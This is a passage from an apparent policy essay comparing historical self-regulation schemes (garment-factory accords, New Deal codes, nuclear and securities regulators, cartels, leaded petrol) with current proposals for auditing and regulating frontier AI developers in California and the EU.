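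When the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93 percent of their repairs, a higher figure than the Accord's for the same year. This does not establish that binding terms made no difference, because the two groups inspected different sets of factories. Many factories also supplied brands in both groups, so a repair made under pressure from the Accord could count towards the Alliance's total. The Alliance may also have gained from having a stricter rival, since its members had to show critics that their scheme was adequate. Neither percentage measures what factories would have done without either scheme, when the government and foreign customers were also pressing them to improve.

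The economist Laura Boudreau tested one part of the Alliance's work in an experiment at 84 factories. Bangladeshi law requires factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many ignored this rule. The Alliance began enforcing it at some of the 84 factories, chosen at random, and Boudreau compared them with the rest. Enforcement led more factories to comply and slightly improved safety, without measurable harm to wages or employment. Better-managed factories improved most, much as American facilities with clean records did when they promised to police themselves. The experiment shows that buyers can make suppliers obey an existing law, but it didn't test how factories would behave without one.

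Critics of the Alliance argued that companies controlled it and that workers had too little say. Factory owners complained that both schemes required expensive repairs while the brands kept pressing for low prices. Some Bangladeshis objected to foreign companies and unions having so much power over a national industry. In 2020, after a long dispute in Bangladesh's courts, the Accord handed its local work to a new council that includes factory owners, brands and unions. Both schemes left out the many factories that supplied none of their members, which still depended on a weaker government programme.

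### Results across many schemes

The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, a British conservation charity, assessed 161 voluntary schemes in *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015). It could include only schemes with enough published evidence to judge. More than 80 percent performed poorly on at least one of three measures: how ambitious their targets were, whether they met them, and how much of the industry took part.

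The test is demanding because a scheme must do acceptably on all three measures to pass. If the measures were independent and a little under 60 percent of schemes did acceptably on each, only about 20 percent would pass. The result is therefore consistent with many schemes doing some good, but it gives less support for relying on them alone, since a scheme with weak targets or few members leaves much of the harm untouched. The charity campaigns for stronger environmental protection. Also, meeting a target does not show that a scheme caused the improvement.

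Studies with comparison groups do not show a clear average effect, and researchers disagree even about individual programmes. The US government's 33/50 programme asked companies to cut their toxic emissions voluntarily. Some studies found that it reduced pollution, while others found no effect. Findings are also mixed for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management with outside certification, but the two studies that Vidovic and colleagues consider the most systematic both found that certified plants reduced pollution more than uncertified ones.

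The better results tend to come from schemes with real penalties. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions applied by "informed outsiders", and cite the nuclear industry, where a government regulator backed the industry's own inspectors. The Accord fits this description, with its engineers, published findings and right to arbitration. Results also seem better where firms gain directly from being careful, as chemical companies do when they avoid explosions.

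The inference is only moderately strong. The Accord introduced inspection, publication and sanctions at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. It also began after a disaster that made buyers unusually willing to act, and it governed factories that depended on those buyers for their income. Frontier developers have some large customers, but no group of buyers with that much power over them has agreed to enforce a safety standard.

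Certification under Responsible Care gives a cleaner test of outside auditing, because the chemical industry's association added auditors to an existing programme and critics could compare the years before and after. The auditors checked management systems, but the association still expelled nobody, and neither pollution nor accidents changed measurably. The White House accord of 2026 also calls for an outside auditor without setting a penalty. The chemical industry's experience is a reason to expect little from these audits unless the accord's signatories give their auditors firm standards to apply and set a penalty for failing to meet them.

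## Self-regulation with government power behind it

The American chemical association never expelled a company for ignoring its safety codes. A government can strengthen a private body like this by giving it legal powers, such as compulsory membership or fines that courts will enforce. It can also threaten to regulate the industry directly if the body is too lax. Some industry bodies have had legal powers without facing a credible threat of this kind, and the results were poor.

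### Just enough enforcement

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a body that polices fraud among its own members, as American stock exchanges do. The body decides how often to investigate members and how to punish those who cheat their customers. Because it serves the members, it investigates less often than customers would like. Competition among the members doesn't correct this. When investigations are rare, customers have to leave members a larger share of the returns to make honesty worthwhile, and members keep that share however hard they compete.

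If the government can also investigate, the self-regulator investigates more, but only enough to keep the government from stepping in. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first inspection of a broker in a year prevents $99,000 in fraud losses, the second $98,000, and so on. An inspection costs the brokers' association $20,000 but the government $40,000, because officials know the business less well.

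Left alone, the association would carry out 10 inspections. The government would then add 50, since every inspection up to the 60th prevents at least $40,000 in losses. If the brokers have to pay for the inspections either way, they would rather have their association do all 60 at half the price. The association then does 50 extra inspections because of the government's threat, and the government does none itself.

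The public gets 60 inspections for $1.2 million instead of $2.4 million. But at $20,000 each, 80 would have been worth doing, and the association has no reason to do the other 20. The result also depends on how capable the government is. If staff cuts raised the cost of a government inspection to $90,000, the government would gain nothing by adding to the association's 10, so the association could safely stop there. In this model, weak government regulation leads to weak self-regulation, whatever powers the law gives the association.

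*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* reports a laboratory test of the 2005 model. The model's predictions held, and government oversight largely offset the market power that self-regulation gave the members, even when the government was less efficient at investigating.

Private investigations can still do harm by replacing other kinds of discipline. In DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, customers can punish poor results by taking their business elsewhere. When a self-regulator starts investigating, this penalty can weaken, which may leave its members better off and their customers worse off.

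### Compulsory cartels and the codes of 1933

Interwar cartels policed their members but struggled with firms that stayed outside. In the 1930s many governments removed that problem by making membership compulsory. *Monopoly Menace* finds that after the crash of 1929 the law required many businesses to join a cartel, in countries as different as liberal Britain and Nazi Germany. Governments hoped that cooperation on prices and output would end the Depression. A German law of July 1933, for example, let the economics minister force outsiders into an existing cartel.

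Legal compulsion did not guarantee control over prices. Britain's Coal Mines Act of 1930 required mine owners in each district to run a scheme of output quotas and minimum prices. But each district set its own minimum, so mines in one district could undercut those in another, and later in the decade the industry had to centralise its selling.

The United States, which had banned such agreements since 1890, made the most ambitious attempt. The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 invited trade associations to draft a "code of fair competition" for their industry and exempted the codes from antitrust law. Once the president approved a code, it bound every firm in the industry, including those outside the association. Violating a code was a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $500 for each day the violation continued.

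The associations negotiated their drafts with a new agency, the National Recovery Administration (NRA). Every code had to include minimum wages, maximum hours and the right of workers to organise. In return, industries asked for limits on competition. The cotton mills, whose code came first, agreed to run their machines for no more than two 40-hour shifts a week. Other codes banned sales below cost, or made firms file their prices where competitors could see them. The agency approved more than 550 codes in under two years. The associations had the statistics and the experience, so officials often bargained over drafts they could not judge well.

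A committee called a code authority then ran each code. The trade association usually supplied most of the committee's members, and firms in the industry paid the committee's expenses. Government representatives could attend meetings but normally had no vote.

A firm that saw a competitor selling below the permitted price complained to the code authority, which tried to settle the matter. If it failed, the complaint went to the NRA's state office and then to Washington. The agency could take away the competitor's Blue Eagle, the emblem that participating businesses displayed. It could then refer the case to the Federal Trade Commission or to a government prosecutor, who might decline it. Complaints about wages and hours mostly went straight to the NRA's own offices, since workers had little reason to trust a committee of employers.

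At first, a shop that lost the emblem risked losing its customers, because millions of consumers had pledged in the summer of 1933 to buy only from firms that displayed it. Public enthusiasm soon faded, and by the spring of 1934 officials were speaking of a compliance crisis. The economists Jason Taylor and Peter Klein argue that firms obeyed the codes while they expected to be punished for cheating, and began to cheat when they saw that punishment was rare.

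The government hesitated to prosecute partly because it doubted the Act would survive in court. In the spring of 1935 it dropped a Supreme Court appeal against William Belcher, an Alabama sawmill owner who had admitted breaking the lumber code. Other sawmill owners could see that they ran little risk in doing the same. The NRA had already suspended the lumber industry's minimum prices in December 1934, because it could not enforce them on thousands of small mills. Some of the punishments that courts did impose seemed absurd. In April 1934 a New Jersey court, applying a state version of the codes, jailed a tailor named Jacob Maged for pressing a suit for 35 cents instead of 40.

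Economists have found that the codes' results varied a good deal by industry. Barbara Alexander's research suggests that cooperation was more likely to fail where firms had very different costs, because a low-cost firm gains most from cutting its price. Taylor studied dozens of manufacturing industries and found that the codes reduced output on average, though the effects depended on what each code contained.

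Cement is one of the clearer cases of a code working as its drafters intended. Using records from individual plants, Mark Chicu, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth found that before the code, a plant tended to charge less when its nearest neighbour had low costs, as competitors would. Under the code that relationship disappeared, which suggests that the plants had stopped competing on price. Cement is a uniform product that is expensive to ship, so each plant had only a few competitors to watch, and the industry needed little help from government to detect cheating.

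The Supreme Court ended the system on 27 May 1935. The Schechter brothers, who ran a poultry slaughterhouse in Brooklyn, had been convicted of breaking the live poultry code, partly for letting customers pick out individual chickens. The justices unanimously overturned the convictions. They held that Congress had handed over its power to make law with almost no standards to guide its use, and also that the brothers' local sales were beyond federal control. The Act had only three weeks left, and many firms had already stopped obeying it.

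Unlike the steel cartel's quotas, the codes had the force of law, but the NRA could not check 550 sets of rules or punish more than a few of the firms that broke them. It also could not take over from a lax code authority, so the threat that motivates the self-regulator in DeMarzo and colleagues' model was missing. A government that gives legal force to AI developers' own rules could have the same problem if its officials can't test the models themselves.

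### Nuclear power and the institute in Atlanta

American nuclear companies founded a private regulator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that ran a reactor joined. INPO had less legal authority than a code authority but a much stronger government agency behind it. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the companies believed that another serious accident at any plant could close them all.

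About every two years, a team of institute staff and engineers from other companies spends around two weeks at each plant. They watch operators at work, examine maintenance and rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The institute has shown the ratings to the companies' chief executives at a private annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant had to face the other executives whose business the plant was endangering. A poor rating can also cost a company money, because the industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to the institute and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

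The public doesn't see the ratings or the reports. Secrecy may make employees more willing to admit mistakes to visiting engineers, but it prevents people who live near a plant from finding out that the plant did badly.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses every reactor, keeps inspectors at every plant and can order a plant to shut down. It doesn't approve the institute's standards, which is why Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, calls the institute an unsupervised self-regulator. But the institute still has government power behind it, because a company that ignores it has to deal with the NRC.

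At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, pressure from other companies changed the management only after the government regulator had shut the plant down. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little in response. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room, which stopped the plant from earning money. The institute's president then sent the company a scathing letter about its management, and the company's two most senior executives left in 1988.

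Safety indicators improved greatly over the institute's first three decades. In 2010, its head, James Ellis, told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and now usually had none. Workers' exposure to radiation also fell sharply. Over the same period, plants' output rose from around 60 percent of their maximum to about 90 percent.

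It is hard to say how much of this the institute achieved, because every company joined at the same time. Responsible Care had non-members for comparison, but the institute had none. The NRC also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience with their reactors. Companies had a strong financial reason to avoid shutdowns too, since an idle reactor can cost its owner around a million dollars a day. Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not get worse when utilities sold reactors to companies that depended on market prices, and may have improved on some measures. Reactor owners might therefore have made many of the same improvements for profit, without the institute.

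The institute and the regulator can also miss the same danger. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining held back the high-pressure coolant. The institute had not caught the corrosion on its visits, and the NRC had let the plant postpone an inspection by several weeks. Government oversight adds little protection if the regulator relies on the same company reports as the private body.

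Much of what helped the institute is missing in AI. Most nuclear companies sold electricity in their own regions, so they lost little by showing each other how to prevent accidents, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. Nuclear engineers also knew fairly well what a safe plant should look like. Above all, no American agency licenses frontier models or keeps its own inspectors at the companies that build them.

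### Stockbrokers and the charge of capture

The American securities industry has a self-regulator with stronger legal powers than the nuclear institute. Three years after the Schechter ruling, Congress let brokers form an association supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) replaced it in 2007. According to Thomas, every brokerage firm that trades securities must join FINRA, and more than 3,000 have. Their fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is nearly as large as the SEC's.

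FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine, suspend or permanently ban them. The SEC has to approve FINRA's rules, although minor changes take effect at once and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. A member can appeal a punishment to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body may not make the final decision in exercising government power.

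The main criticism is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public. Critics found good evidence of it in the 1990s at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, and dealers on the Nasdaq market avoided the odd eighths, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The association had failed to stop the practice before two academics, William Christie and Paul Schultz, exposed it in 1994. In 1996 the SEC censured the association and made it spend $100 million on better enforcement.

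Government supervision came late here, but it led to changes in who ran the association. A majority of FINRA's directors must now come from outside the industry. Supervisors can also fail. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran an enormous fraud for many years while the SEC received repeated warnings about him.

### Who would license, pay and overrule in AI

By the end of 2026 nobody had set up an AI equivalent of FINRA, but some had been proposed, and both California and the European Union had backed some private checks with public authority. The table compares them by who gives permission, who pays for the work and who makes the final decision.

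| Scheme | Who licenses or approves | Who pays | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's self-regulatory body (proposed) | A new federal agency recognises the body and approves its rules | AI developers, through fees | The agency |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California (signed September 2026) | A state agency registers auditors and gives some a higher status | Usually the company that wants the audit | The agency can remove an auditor, but not stop a model |
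| California's expert recommendations (November 2026, not binding) | The state licenses auditors and sets the standards | Developers, perhaps with auditors that the state assigns | State officials, subject to review by a court |
| EU code of practice | Nobody licenses developers; EU bodies judge whether the code is adequate | Developers, for their own tests | The European Commission |

Thomas proposes that Congress require every AI company above certain thresholds, such as computing power or research spending, to join one self-regulatory body. The Frontier Model Forum could become that body. Companies such as xAI, which Thomas lists as the only major developer outside the Forum, would then have to join. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. The supervising agency would have the final say on rules and punishments, partly to address the constitutional objection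 that FINRA has faced.

If a model scored above a set level on the body's test for biological risks, its developer would have to run further tests before releasing it. If the results were poor, the developer would have to add safeguards or withhold the model. If the developer released it anyway, the body could suspend the model and impose a fine with the force of federal law, and the agency could sue if the body did nothing.

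This would do much that the White House accord doesn't. A developer could not escape the rules by leaving. Competitors could agree on safety standards without breaking antitrust law, because Congress would have authorised the cooperation. The body could also update its tests quickly, because minor changes would take effect immediately, as they do at FINRA.

Capture is the obvious risk, since the body would have perhaps a dozen members, all rich and powerful. If 12 developers each had a seat, the board would need at least 13 independent directors to outvote them. Thomas replies that such a small group is also easier to watch than 3,000 brokers, and that companies already influence policy through lobbying that the public can't see. That is reasonable, but by DeMarzo and colleagues' reasoning, the body would still be only as strict as necessary to keep the agency from acting. The agency would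 need people who could test a frontier model without the body's help, and would have to pay enough to hire them away from the companies.

Other designs would let several private bodies compete. A developer that joined a government-certified body would get some protection from lawsuits. If one member's carelessness caused the body to lose its certification, all the members would lose that protection. This should make members want strict standards, but Thomas objects that peer pressure would be weak in a body with only a few members. Developers might also look for the most lenient body.

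### California's licensed auditors

California's SB 813 began as a scheme of that kind. According to the versions of the bill summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state attorney general would have chosen private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would have had to prove otherwise. A lax certifier could therefore have made it harder for people hurt by its mistakes to win compensation.

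The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 is much weaker. A state agency will designate qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations" and can withdraw that status for conflicts of interest or poor work. But the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any developer to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This preserves victims' rights but removes most of developers' legal incentive to ask for an audit.

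The company under review may pay its auditor at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An auditor who hopes to be hired again may still feel pressure to please the company, as under the White House accord. Thomas criticised an earlier version of the bill for giving AI companies no direct part in setting standards. The final version brings engineers from competing companies into working groups with safety experts, but the state agency makes the decisions.

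AB 1405, signed the same day, is compulsory for auditors. From 2029, they must register with the state before selling audits of whether an AI company's controls comply with California law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They must pay a yearly fee and may not take on a client if a financial or business tie could reasonably be expected to affect their judgement, or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. A violation can lead to removal from the registry, which would stop the auditor from selling these audits in California. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so investigators could consult them after an accident.

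CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who co-authored the bill, as saying that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". Unlike the White House accord, the two laws make it more likely that a developer's auditor is competent and independent. But a developer that expects a bad result can still avoid being audited.

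On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to move faster. It must now publish the criteria for verification organizations by May 2027 and open the registry that year. He also asked four outside experts how to strengthen the state's laws. The recommendations that followed in November would remove most of the choice the September laws leave developers. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sums them up as standards set by the state, "not companies themselves", with independent testing throughout a model's training and use.

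The experts also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors instead of letting developers keep choosing them. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

Under California's proposal, auditors would have to give regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could order a developer to halt a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the order would stand while a court reviewed it. But UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that none of this is binding unless the legislature passes it. If it does, California would have something close to the NRC's power to shut down a reactor, and developers would have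 a much stronger reason to satisfy their auditors. Officials would still have to recognise the danger in time, which the NRC failed to do at Davis-Besse.

### The European code of practice

The European Union started with a law and then offered companies a voluntary way to show they were obeying it. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting about a thousand companies, researchers and other groups, so developers influenced the text but didn't write it. The Commission and a board of officials from the member states then judged the code adequate.

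A developer that signs the code can cite it as evidence that it complies with the Act. One that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means and may face more questions from officials. Most of the large American developers signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still applies to both companies.

This makes the code harder to abandon than a company's own safety framework. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which no law required it to keep. A developer that withdrew from the European code would lose a convenient way to prove compliance but would still have every duty the code was meant to satisfy. Signatories do keep a good deal of discretion, because they write their own safety frameworks under the code, including the level of risk they consider acceptable.

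The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test models and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The NRA's $500 fines failed mainly because firms did not expect to pay them. How strictly developers follow the European code will likewise depend on whether they think the Commission's experts could find a breach and would act on it.

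## Whether self-regulation delays or prevents government rules

Companies often make voluntary commitments before there is a law, and these can affect whether one follows, how soon it comes and how strict it is. The European Union reversed this order for AI, passing its law before it asked developers to sign a code.

If the builders in a district already wait until nine to start drilling, few councillors will spend time on a by-law that bans it before eight. A promise can also split the people who want a law. Suppose some residents want quiet mornings and others want less dust. Once the builders promise quiet mornings, the residents who cared only about noise stop campaigning, and the rest may be too few to get anything done about dust. Officials can say they want to see whether the promise works, and a fair trial may take years. When the council does act, it will probably start from the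 builders' own code because that text already exists, and anything the code left out will then look like an extra demand.

A promise can also make a law easier to pass. Builders who have waited until eight for two years and still finished their houses on time can't easily claim that a by-law would ruin them. They may even want one, because it would bind competitors who still start at six. According to Innes and Sam (2008), companies' motives for cutting pollution voluntarily include discouraging environmental groups from lobbying for tighter standards and bringing about tighter standards that raise rivals' costs. But a firm that wants to burden its rivals would want the law to require only what the firm already does.

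### Doing just enough

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled firms that voluntarily cut pollution to keep a law from being considered. The firms first decide how much to cut. People harmed by the remaining pollution then decide whether to organise, which is expensive. If they do, they and the firms lobby against each other over a legal standard.

The model treats politics as a market that newcomers might enter. An established firm usually keeps newcomers out of a market by worsening their prospects, for example by building enough spare capacity for a price war. In this model, firms keep people out of politics by making them better off, so that they have less to gain from a law.

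In an invented example, a town sits next to some chemical plants, and all figures cover the whole life of a possible law. Each percentage point cut from the plants' emissions is worth $1 million to the town. A cut of x percent costs the plants x²/100, in millions of dollars, so each further point is more expensive than the last. A campaign would cost the townspeople $20 million and would certainly produce a law requiring a 50 percent cut.

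If the plants do nothing, the townspeople spend $20 million campaigning for the law and gain $50 million from cleaner air, which leaves them $30 million better off. If the plants voluntarily cut pollution by 30 percent, the law would add only $20 million in benefits. That equals the cost of the campaign, so the townspeople have no reason to start one. In general, if a law would require a cut of L points, each point is worth b to the townspeople, and a campaign costs K, the smallest voluntary cut that prevents the campaign is L − K/b.

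The table compares the two outcomes. Its last two rows add downwind villages that also suffer from the pollution but are too scattered to organise. Each point is worth $2 million to them.

| | Law after a campaign | Voluntary cut |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in emissions | 50 percent | 30 percent |
| Town's gain after campaign costs | $30 million | $30 million |
| Cost to the plants | $25 million | $9 million |
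| Net gain for town and plants | $5 million | $21 million |
| Villages' gain | $100 million | $60 million |
| Net gain for everyone | $105 million | $81 million |

Without the villages, the voluntary cut is the better outcome, even though the air is dirtier than under the law. The town is equally well off, the plants save $16 million, and nobody has to pay for a campaign. With the villages, the voluntary cut is worse by $24 million. The plants can ignore the villagers because only the town can threaten them with a law. People who might suffer from a rare disaster many years from now are in much the same position as the villagers.

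The townspeople lose too if they believe a promise the plants don't keep. If the plants promise 30 percent and deliver 10 percent, the town gains $10 million instead of the $30 million a campaign would have brought.

The size of the voluntary cut also depends on what a campaign costs. If the campaigners disband and starting again would cost $40 million, the plants can shrink their cut from 30 percent to 10 percent without provoking a new campaign. A promise that divides the campaigners can therefore save the plants enough later to cover its cost.

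Maxwell and colleagues found some support for their theory in data on toxic chemicals. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases when the threat increased. But in places where many people join such groups, customers and employees may also put pressure on firms directly.

In the model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017), the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. The regulator has a reason to wait because the firm may act first and make a rule unnecessary, but the harm continues in the meantime. When a regulator is present in the model, the firm regulates itself to prevent a public rule, while activists start and continue boycotts to make that rule more likely.

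A weak voluntary agreement is not always the reason a law is absent. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) considers programmes in which a government offers firms good publicity and a little technical help in return for meeting environmental goals. Officials may use these weak tools because political opposition has already made a tax impossible. An observer who sees only a modest promise and no law therefore can't tell whether the promise blocked the law or the law would have failed anyway.

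### What a pledge does to support for a law

An experiment can separate those two explanations, at least for people's opinions. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) used experiments to test how three groups that can demand environmental rules (voters, activists and government officials) responded when firms adopted voluntary environmental programmes. The researchers recruited the activists with help from Audubon, an American bird conservation organisation.

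Relatively modest voluntary programmes made the public, activists and officials less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect on officials and activists matters most, because they can keep pushing a proposal after the public has lost interest. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined, so a pledge that leaves out some large firms should do less to delay or prevent a law.

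The experiments measured what people said they wanted soon after learning about a programme. A real campaign lasts for years, during which an accident or a broken promise can change people's minds again. Opponents also have time to point out how little the firms have offered.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that researchers had seldom asked whether companies' voluntary action changes what voters want from government. Its two studies tested support for laws that would require what companies had already begun to do. An announcement by companies could increase that support, though the effect depended on people's political orientation. The announcement may increase support by convincing people that the problem is real.

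Both results could be right because they concern different laws. A pledge may raise support for a law that requires the same thing and lower support for a stricter one. In the town, a voluntary cut of 30 percent would then make it easier to pass a law requiring 30 percent and harder to pass one requiring 50 percent.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether AI developers' pledges change support for a law. The closest study measured people's existing preferences for how AI should be governed. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether they were national or international.

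People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that favoured innovation. Support for government control and company control differed by only about 3 points. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government control, those in India and South Africa had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred company control. For AI in the workplace, respondents across the seven countries as a whole had no clear preference.

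American polls with direct questions about voluntary rules show a much larger gap. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 percent to 22 percent. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and people answering a direct question don't have to weigh government involvement against anything else. When Lundgren and Tallberg had people weigh it against safety, safety mattered more. So a voluntary pledge might satisfy people who care more about safety than about who is in charge.

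But a pledge can reassure people only if they believe it. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, found that 9.1 percent thought AI companies' own proposals for regulation were mainly meant to protect the public. This distrust could make AI pledges less effective at holding back a law than the environmental programmes in the experiments. Officials, who often deal with the companies directly, may be easier to persuade than voters.

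### Geneva, 1927

In May 1927 the League of Nations held a World Economic Conference in Geneva, where cartels were one of the main subjects. Governments appointed most of the delegates, but the delegates did not formally speak for them.

The French industrialist and politician Louis Loucheur had proposed the conference. Politicians found it difficult to open up trade between countries that would not lower their tariffs, and he wanted cartels to do it instead. Étienne Clémentel, the founding president of the International Chamber of Commerce, also recommended cartels as a way to avoid excessive tariffs. The steel cartel, then eight months old, seemed to prove that French and German producers could cooperate.

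Bertilorenzi's *Legitimising Cartels* reports that several experts who wrote papers for the League were more doubtful. Julius Hirsch, a German economist, warned that cartels could act as hidden protectionism. William Oualid objected that many of them worked against trade unions. The Swedish economist Gustav Cassel was the only one who considered cartels harmful to general welfare. *Monopoly Menace* describes how socialists and trade unionists generally accepted cartels but wanted more public control over them, and some wanted workers to have seats on cartel boards.

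Even the cartels' defenders agreed that governments knew too little about them. This admission was dangerous for the cartels, because a request for information could lead to an official international register, and a register could lead to supervision. The defenders argued that the agreements were private contracts and should stay as independent as possible from governments and international bodies.

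The conference didn't set up a register. In its final report, it declared that cartels were "good or bad according to the spirit which rules the constitution and operation" of their agreements (quoted in *The Bretton Woods Moment*, 2021). It judged that spirit by whether the people in charge had a sense of the general interest, a standard no inspector could have tested a cartel against. The conference asked the League to monitor the agreements and publish information about them, but gave it no power to demand that information.

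The League and the Chamber of Commerce then formed a joint committee to study cartels. One of its experts, Paul de Rousiers, argued that the committee should only survey cartels, since national penalties were enough to protect the public. The League's staff used the business press to compile tables of each cartel's headquarters, duration, purpose and members' nationalities. The Chamber complained that the tables didn't show how cartels really worked, and suggested asking the people who ran them. In December 1929 the committee invited Aloys Meyer, who chaired the steel cartel, Louis Marlio, who chaired the aluminium cartel, and Harry McGowan of Imperial Chemical Industries. At the time, the steel cartel's leaders knew it was barely limiting output.

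Bertilorenzi argues that the committee helped make cartels respectable and protect them from public control. A kind of register did appear in the late 1930s, but it was meant to promote a favourable view of cartels.

The conference would probably not have created an international regulator even without the promise of responsible self-government. The League could not compel companies to act, the United States was not a member, national laws differed too much, and many governments liked cartels. The promise most plausibly prevented a public register with a duty to report, which might have shown outsiders by 1930 how little the steel cartel was doing. Even that is uncertain, because governments might have approved such a register and then let firms ignore it.

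After 1945 most Western governments turned against cartels. American officials had grown uneasy in the 1930s, when they discovered agreements between American companies and German ones such as I.G. Farben. During the war, the public came to associate cartels with the Nazi regime. In the Alcoa case of 1945, an American court held that US antitrust law applied to agreements made abroad if they were meant to affect US imports and did so. This let American prosecutors pursue foreign cartels without waiting for an international treaty.

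European governments followed, though less enthusiastically. The treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951 banned private agreements to fix prices or output. Britain required firms to register restrictive agreements from 1956, almost 30 years after the delegates in Geneva avoided a register. West Germany passed a general law against cartels in 1957, the same year the Treaty of Rome established competition rules for the new common market.

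The reversal was only partial. International agreements on commodities such as tin and coffee continued with government support, and American law still exempted shipping cartels. *Monopoly Menace* finds that critics in the 1930s had made many of the arguments that governments later adopted, but remained marginal until the war brought new coalitions to power. The reversal came from this political change rather than from officials collecting enough evidence on how cartels worked. Without the war, the tolerant policy of 1927 might have lasted much longer.

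### Leaded petrol

Tetraethyl lead prevents the knocking that damages petrol engines, but it is extremely poisonous. Engineers at General Motors discovered its effect on engines in 1921, and in 1924 the company and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell it. That October, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died after going violently insane, and dozens more fell ill. Deaths at two other plants brought the total to at least a dozen. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the sale of leaded petrol.

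Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925, and the US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, convened a conference in Washington. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive a "gift of God" for a country that needed to save oil. Robert Kehoe, the company's medical adviser, argued that the factories could be made safe and that nobody had shown any danger to the public. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that the whole country would be using leaded petrol before anyone noticed.

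Cumming appointed a committee of scientists, who had about seven months to investigate. They examined 252 men in Ohio, mainly drivers and garage workers, and found no clear cases of lead poisoning from the petrol. In January 1926 they reported that there were no good grounds to ban it, as long as suitable regulations controlled its distribution and use. They also warned that longer exposure might prove harmful, and asked for public money to continue the research.

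Sales resumed that year. The industry accepted safety rules for its factories and a voluntary limit of three cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead per gallon, which was about the most that refiners already used. Congress did not pay for the further studies. For roughly the next four decades, Kehoe and other industry-funded scientists did most of the research on lead in petrol. When the industry asked for a higher limit in the late 1950s, the Surgeon General agreed to four cubic centimetres.

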